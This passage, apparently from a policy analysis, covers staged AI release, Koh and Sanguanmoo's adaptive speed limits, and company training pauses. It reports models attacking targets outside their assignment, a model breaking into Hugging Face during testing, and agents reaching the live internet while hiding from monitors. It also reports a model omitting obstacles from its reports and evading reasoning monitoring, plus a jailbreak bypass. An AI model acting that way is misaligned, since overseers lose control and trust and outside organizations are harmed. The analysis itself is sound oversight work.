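Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, is the best-documented recent case of a staged release. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic held the model back from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On April 7, 2026, the company announced that it was giving the model to a group of large technology and finance companies and over 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also planned to test new safeguards first on a less dangerous model, where a failure would do less harm.

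| Date in 2026 | Who got access | State of the safeguards, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations | Still to be developed |
| June 2 | About 150 more, once they met security requirements | Strong enough ones still didn't exist at any company it knew of |
| June 9 | The public, through Fable 5; vetted partners, through Mythos 5 | Robust enough for general release |

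The last two rows are a week apart. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) calls strong and precise safeguards a major challenge that the company had not yet met. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* then reports the company saying that months of improvement had made the safeguards good enough. More than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards in general. Anthropic may simply have finished its tests that week, but a regulator should ask for the result that changed the decision.

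#### What the limited release taught

Anthropic's May 22 *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the apparently serious flaws in that code and confirmed that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent serious.

The more surprising lesson was that people couldn't fix the flaws fast enough. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and others who maintain open-source software, and they had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. In response, Anthropic wrote in June that it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

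Critics doubt that this made anyone much safer. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details. After about five months, the security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings, of which 202 (0.8 percent) had been fixed. That total is close to the 23,019 that Anthropic had reported from open-source projects in May, so it probably leaves out flaws partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Still, if a stage is meant to let defenders prepare, the regulator should count the patches users have installed rather than the flaws the model has found.

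About 50 organizations learned all this, while hundreds of millions of people later had access to Fable 5. For this kind of knowledge, skill and access to important code mattered far more than the number of users. But the partners were vetted defenders, so they couldn't show what strangers would try. The public release revealed more about that. Fable 5's safeguards had withstood the 1,000 hours of testing, but within three days of launch the government had ordered the suspension because of the Amazon researchers' bypass.

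Releasing in stages also gave Anthropic time, which is easy to confuse with what it learned from the stages. Anthropic improved its safeguards during the two months between the preview and Fable 5. Much of that work was learning by waiting, since Anthropic could have done it without partners.

In this case, staged release has become a lasting way of sorting users by how much Anthropic trusts them, and the stages did not end with everyone getting the same access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Fable 5 passed risky requests, including some legitimate ones, to a weaker model because Anthropic wanted to be cautious at launch. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows the same arrangement for a later version, with Mythos 5.2 for vetted organizations and Fable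 5.2 for the public.

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI moved GPT-6 Astra through its stages much faster. According to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company began with a limited set of organizations on September 3 and would add paying ChatGPT users and developers "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios described a similar approach in June, when OpenAI gave only vetted researchers and government and corporate partners unrestricted use of its models with strong hacking abilities.

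A first stage of release that lasts a few days can reveal a crash or an obvious bypass, but not much about harms that take weeks to appear. It also leaves the company hardly any time to act on what it learns. The stage's value as a source of information depends on how long it lasts, which is one reason to limit how quickly access expands.

Some of the most useful evidence about Astra came from a pre-release test. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute tested a version with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator would hope to find this kind of precursor before a release, and the institute found it without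 putting a real target at risk.

### Testing can use the allowance too

Some tests are less well contained. In July 2026, several incidents came to light in which models under evaluation had harmed outside organizations, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

A regulator therefore can't treat a closed test as free of risk. Tests of dangerous abilities may even be riskier per hour than ordinary use, because evaluators often switch off the safeguards and give the model tools to find the limits of what it can do. Suppose testing a dangerous model carries a tenth of the catastrophe risk of releasing it for a year. In Example 2, full release of a model that may be dangerous has an expected loss of 60 from that danger, so the test has an expected loss of 6. The test also uses 0.03 points of the allowance, compared with 0.3 for release. With the realistic *q* of 0.43, waiting was worth about 56.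 Subtracting the test's expected loss leaves about 50, no more than the value of releasing now.

Stricter isolation lowers this risk, but it can make the test less like real use and easier for the model to detect. If real internet access would raise *q* from 0.43 to 0.6, the better information is worth about 10. The regulator should allow access only if the extra expected loss from the test is smaller than that, and should subtract the extra risk from the allowance before the test begins.

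## Writing a release rule and keeping to it

By the time a wait ends, the company has a finished model and a launch date, and officials have seen the test result. Each side can then argue for the reading of the result that suits it. The regulator can prevent this by writing down, before the test begins, what it will do after each possible result. It should also fix how the evaluator will score the test, since METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how METR counted cheating.

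### A rule for Example 2

In Example 2, the model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and releasing it now is worth 50. Releasing it next year is worthwhile if the chance of danger is then below one in seven. Suppose the regulator can use the test from the opening example, which 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones fail. In this test, the evaluator gives the model 200 simulated jobs and counts how often it tries to break out of its test environment. The result has a 90 percent chance of arriving within the year, and running the test carries a tenth of the risk of releasing the model.

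The rule could read as follows:

1. The company may not release the model this year. The evaluator may test it in isolation, which uses 0.03 points of the allowance.
2. If the model tries to break out in no more than 2 of the 200 jobs, the regulator approves a hosted release to all customers. Unclear cases count as attempts.
3. If it tries in 3 or more, the regulator refuses. One clean retest does not reverse the refusal.
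4. If the company retrains the model after the test begins, the result lapses and the evaluator starts again.
5. If the released model makes a confirmed attempt to escape its operator's control, the company withdraws it within 24 hours. Only the regulator can allow it back.
6. The wait ends after 12 months. The regulator may extend it once, by three months, if the evaluator names a new date and sees more than a 13 percent chance of meeting it. If there is still no result, the regulator decides on its existing estimate, but it refuses if the company caused the delay.
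7. The head of the regulator decides and publishes the reasons together with the result. The evaluator reports to the regulator, and the company can't change the report.

| Outcome | Probability | Chance that the model is dangerous | Decision | Allowance used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 75% | 2.4% | Approve | 0.10 points |
| Fail | 15% | 47% | Refuse | 0.03 points |
| No result | 10% | 10% | Approve, unless the company caused the delay | 0.33 points |

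The rule is worth about 59, leaving aside extensions and obstruction. Waiting has a 90 percent chance of producing a result, in which case it is worth 69, and a 10 percent chance of producing none, in which case it is worth 30. The weighted average is about 65, and the risk of the test itself reduces that by 6.

After a good result, the release is worth 83 on average, and the regulator has 0.9 points left for other models. But about one in forty models that pass is still dangerous, which is why the rule includes clause 5. The figure of 59 includes no value for that clause because Example 2 assumes that nobody can withdraw the model.

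If a model fails the test, releasing it would lose 229 on average, because a dangerous model loses six times what a safe one gains. The company will point out, correctly, that more than half of the models that fail are safe, and it may ask for a second test. Even if that test is just as good and makes its mistakes for unrelated reasons, a clean result lowers the chance of danger only to 16.5 percent, still above the one in seven at which release breaks even. Two clean retests would lower it to about 4 percent. In practice, a model that can fool one test may fool the next in the same way, so clean retests lower the chance by less than this.

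**No result.** The estimate is still 10 percent, so the regulator approves. If the estimate had started at 20 percent, the regulator would refuse. The regulator needs to work out this default in advance, because whoever benefits from it has a reason to let the test fall behind schedule. Here the company benefits, so clause 6 makes an exception for obstruction. Obstruction alone also raises the estimate from 10 percent to above one in seven if companies with dangerous models are more than one and a half times as likely as other companies to obstruct a test.

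The 13 percent in clause 6 is the chance of a result above which an extension is worthwhile. Extending by three months loses about 5, a quarter of the year's 20, and a result raises the value of the later decision by 39, from 30 to 69, so the chance must be above 5/39. An evaluator who has already missed one date could easily claim a chance that high, so the rule allows only one extension.

### Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit

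The rule above allows either no release or a full one. If a company can expand a release in steps, the regulator needs a limit for each date. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, work out what kind of limit to set.

In their model, a company chooses the scale of a technology in each period but can never reduce it. A larger scale brings society greater gains if the technology is good and greater losses if it is bad. People learn whether the technology is good or bad partly as scale grows and partly as time passes. Scale and time can interact, as when a side effect shows up only after enough time has passed. The company always knows at least as much as the regulator.

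The company also cares less about harm than society does, or gains more from success. If society's payoff is *v*, the company's is *g*(*v*), where *g* is zero at zero, increasing and convex. If the company in Example 2 bears only a tenth of the harm, next year it will want to release the model if the chance of danger is below 62.5 percent. Society's limit is one in seven, so the company would release a model that had failed the test.

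The regulator can use taxes, caps or a mixture, and can change them as it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result, whatever the company secretly knows and however little it cares about harm. They find that this policy is an *adaptive speed limit*. At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the scale it would choose if it ran the company itself, using only what it knows by then. The company may choose any scale up to the cap without paying anything.

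No policy can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by running the company itself, because the company may have no extra knowledge to contribute. The cap guarantees at least that much. If the company expands up to the cap, society gets what the regulator planned. If the company stays below it, it must have had bad news or be waiting to learn more. Since the company is less worried about harm than society is, any reason that makes it hold back is an even stronger reason for society to want it to. In the example, the company holds back on its own only when it thinks the chance of danger is above 62.5 percent, which is well above the level at which society would want it to stop.

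#### Would the regulator still want to follow it?

A regulator can announce a rule that it later regrets. The company may act strategically to influence future policy. The regulator may learn that the company is not the kind its rule was designed for. Or the technology may have spread so far that the regulator no longer has a reason to follow through.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if the regulator never has a reason to replace it with one that does at least as well in every case and better in some. They prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy among those with the best worst-case guarantee. Intuitively, the cap it sets for each date is the one the regulator would choose on that date.

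The rule for Example 2 has a similar advantage because its thresholds come from the payoffs at the time of the decision. In month twelve, the regulator has the same reason to refuse a failed model as it had when it wrote the rule. A threat to ban the company for ten years after one failure might scare it into being careful, but the regulator would want to drop the ban as soon as a repaired model passed.

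Time consistency doesn't help if the regulator's aims change, for example after an election or heavy lobbying. Publishing the rule makes such a change visible, and putting it into law makes the change harder.

Fixing a rule early may waste what people learn later. Gan estimates this loss for a rule that commits a company to fixed shares of computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. In his scenario, the loss is small unless safety research also makes models more capable. The loss should be even smaller for a rule that responds to test results.

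#### What the proof assumes

The model has only two states, and in each a larger scale either always helps or always harms. If a technology helps at a moderate scale but harms at a large one, the argument can fail. The company may stop expanding while society would still gain from wider use, and a cap can't make it expand further.

The regulator must also be able to enforce a hard cap, because the guarantee fails if the company can exceed the cap in secret. Some limits are easier to enforce than others. Gan notes that outsiders can detect large amounts of computing power, and that cloud providers can tell whether customers are training a model or using one. It is harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable.

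If the regulator knows something important that the company doesn't, such as secret intelligence about an attack, the company's choice to stay below the cap no longer shows that staying below it is best. The regulator can solve this by sharing the information, if it is allowed to.

In the model, scale can never fall, so bad news can stop further growth but can't lead to a recall. This assumption fits open weights. For a hosted AI model, a regulator can do better by adding a withdrawal clause like clause 5.

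The model also has only one company, and a cap does much less if it applies to only one of several competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing companies in the same 18-month scenario as Gan's work on ceilings and deadlines. A common rule for all three would lengthen the scenario to 69 months and lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit may be lost. The inputs are still judgments, so the comparison is more useful than the exact numbers.

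Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties or speed limit. In his model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. The AI Futures Project's proposed monthly risk cap would come closer to a speed limit, if a government could enforce it on every company.

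Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them. In 2026, the companies answered these questions themselves.

### OpenAI's pauses

On August 18, 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment". It didn't say how much evidence would be enough, so nobody outside the company could tell when it had met the condition. OpenAI later wrote that it had held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra for more than two weeks.

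The same announcement contains a much better rule for single incidents. If OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule specifies the finding that triggers it, the deadline, the people responsible and what happens if they are still unsure. Outsiders still can't check whether staff follow it, but an auditor with access to the logs could.

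OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dated to 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The new version may well be stricter, and OpenAI was adding safeguards at the time, but a limit does little to constrain a company that can change it once its models get there.

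The next pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. This condition depends on the company's own confidence, which outsiders can't observe.

OpenAI did use the pause to test its security. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on October 1. It said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Finding no such route could have been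 a good condition for resuming if OpenAI had published it beforehand and defined "trivially".

The public learned of the restart three weeks later, on October 23, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

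OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the restart, proposes a more formal condition, under which companies would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. OpenAI treats full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a long-term aim and is still working on a framework. Such documentation could let outsiders check a decision to resume, provided they can read and reject it.

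### The release that OpenAI shelved

In late September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorized scope or how it described its work to users. Both reasons are clear enough for a regulator to turn into tests, but OpenAI didn't name a score that a later model would have to reach.

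OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, showed more signs of recognizing tests, and was better in some tests at evading the monitoring of its reasoning.

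Honest reporting was one of OpenAI's two stated concerns, and on one measure of it the new model did worse than the one already on the market. Because that comparison is with an earlier model, it doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 has the problems that stopped GPT-6.1. If OpenAI had published a pass mark in September, readers could have checked in November whether the model met it. Instead, they have to take the company's word that the improvement was large enough.

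A day after the release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

### Anthropic's pauses and its changed pledge

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic is not known to have published a test for ending that pause.

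In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced the 14-day wait before using new models for AI research. Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it waited 14 days. But besides a fixed number of days, a rule needs a test to run during the wait and a result that would extend it.

Anthropic once made a more general commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

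A reasonable argument supports this change. If a rival is likely to release first, waiting can be worth less than going ahead, as in Example 2. Gan's model also suggests that one company's restraint achieves only part of what a common rule would. But in a close race, no company has a significant lead, so if every company adopted this condition, none would have to pause. The company also judges for itself how large its lead is. A firmer version would state how to measure the lead and how large a lead counts as significant, and would commit the company to pause if its rivals accepted the same rule.

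Anthropic's later pauses show that a company can stop without a pledge. But it can also start again whenever it likes, and outsiders can't hold it to a condition it hasn't published.

### Signs of a bad decision

Four signs suggest that a decision to wait or release is bad, and anyone can look for them without knowing much about AI.

- **Nobody can name a finding that would change the decision.** A regulator that is waiting for "more research" has a *q* close to zero, so in Example 2 it gives up 50 to get 30. A company that promises to "monitor closely" after release has the same problem if no observation would make it withdraw the model.
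- **Officials renew the wait without new evidence.** Four extensions of three months lose another 20 in Example 2, as much as the original wait. Each missed date should also lower the estimate that the next one will hold. Anyone asking for more time should explain what went wrong and what will be different.
- **The test could fail and nothing would happen.** If a company has already published the weights, a later test can't bring them back. If officials have promised approval whatever the result, the test only delays the release. A simple check is to ask who would have to act after a failure, and whether that person has agreed to do it.
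- **The analysis counts costs on one side only.** If an official leaves out the 20 lost through delay in Example 2, waiting wins for any *q* above zero. If a company leaves out the 600, releasing now appears to be worth 110 and waiting only 90, so no test could ever justify a delay.
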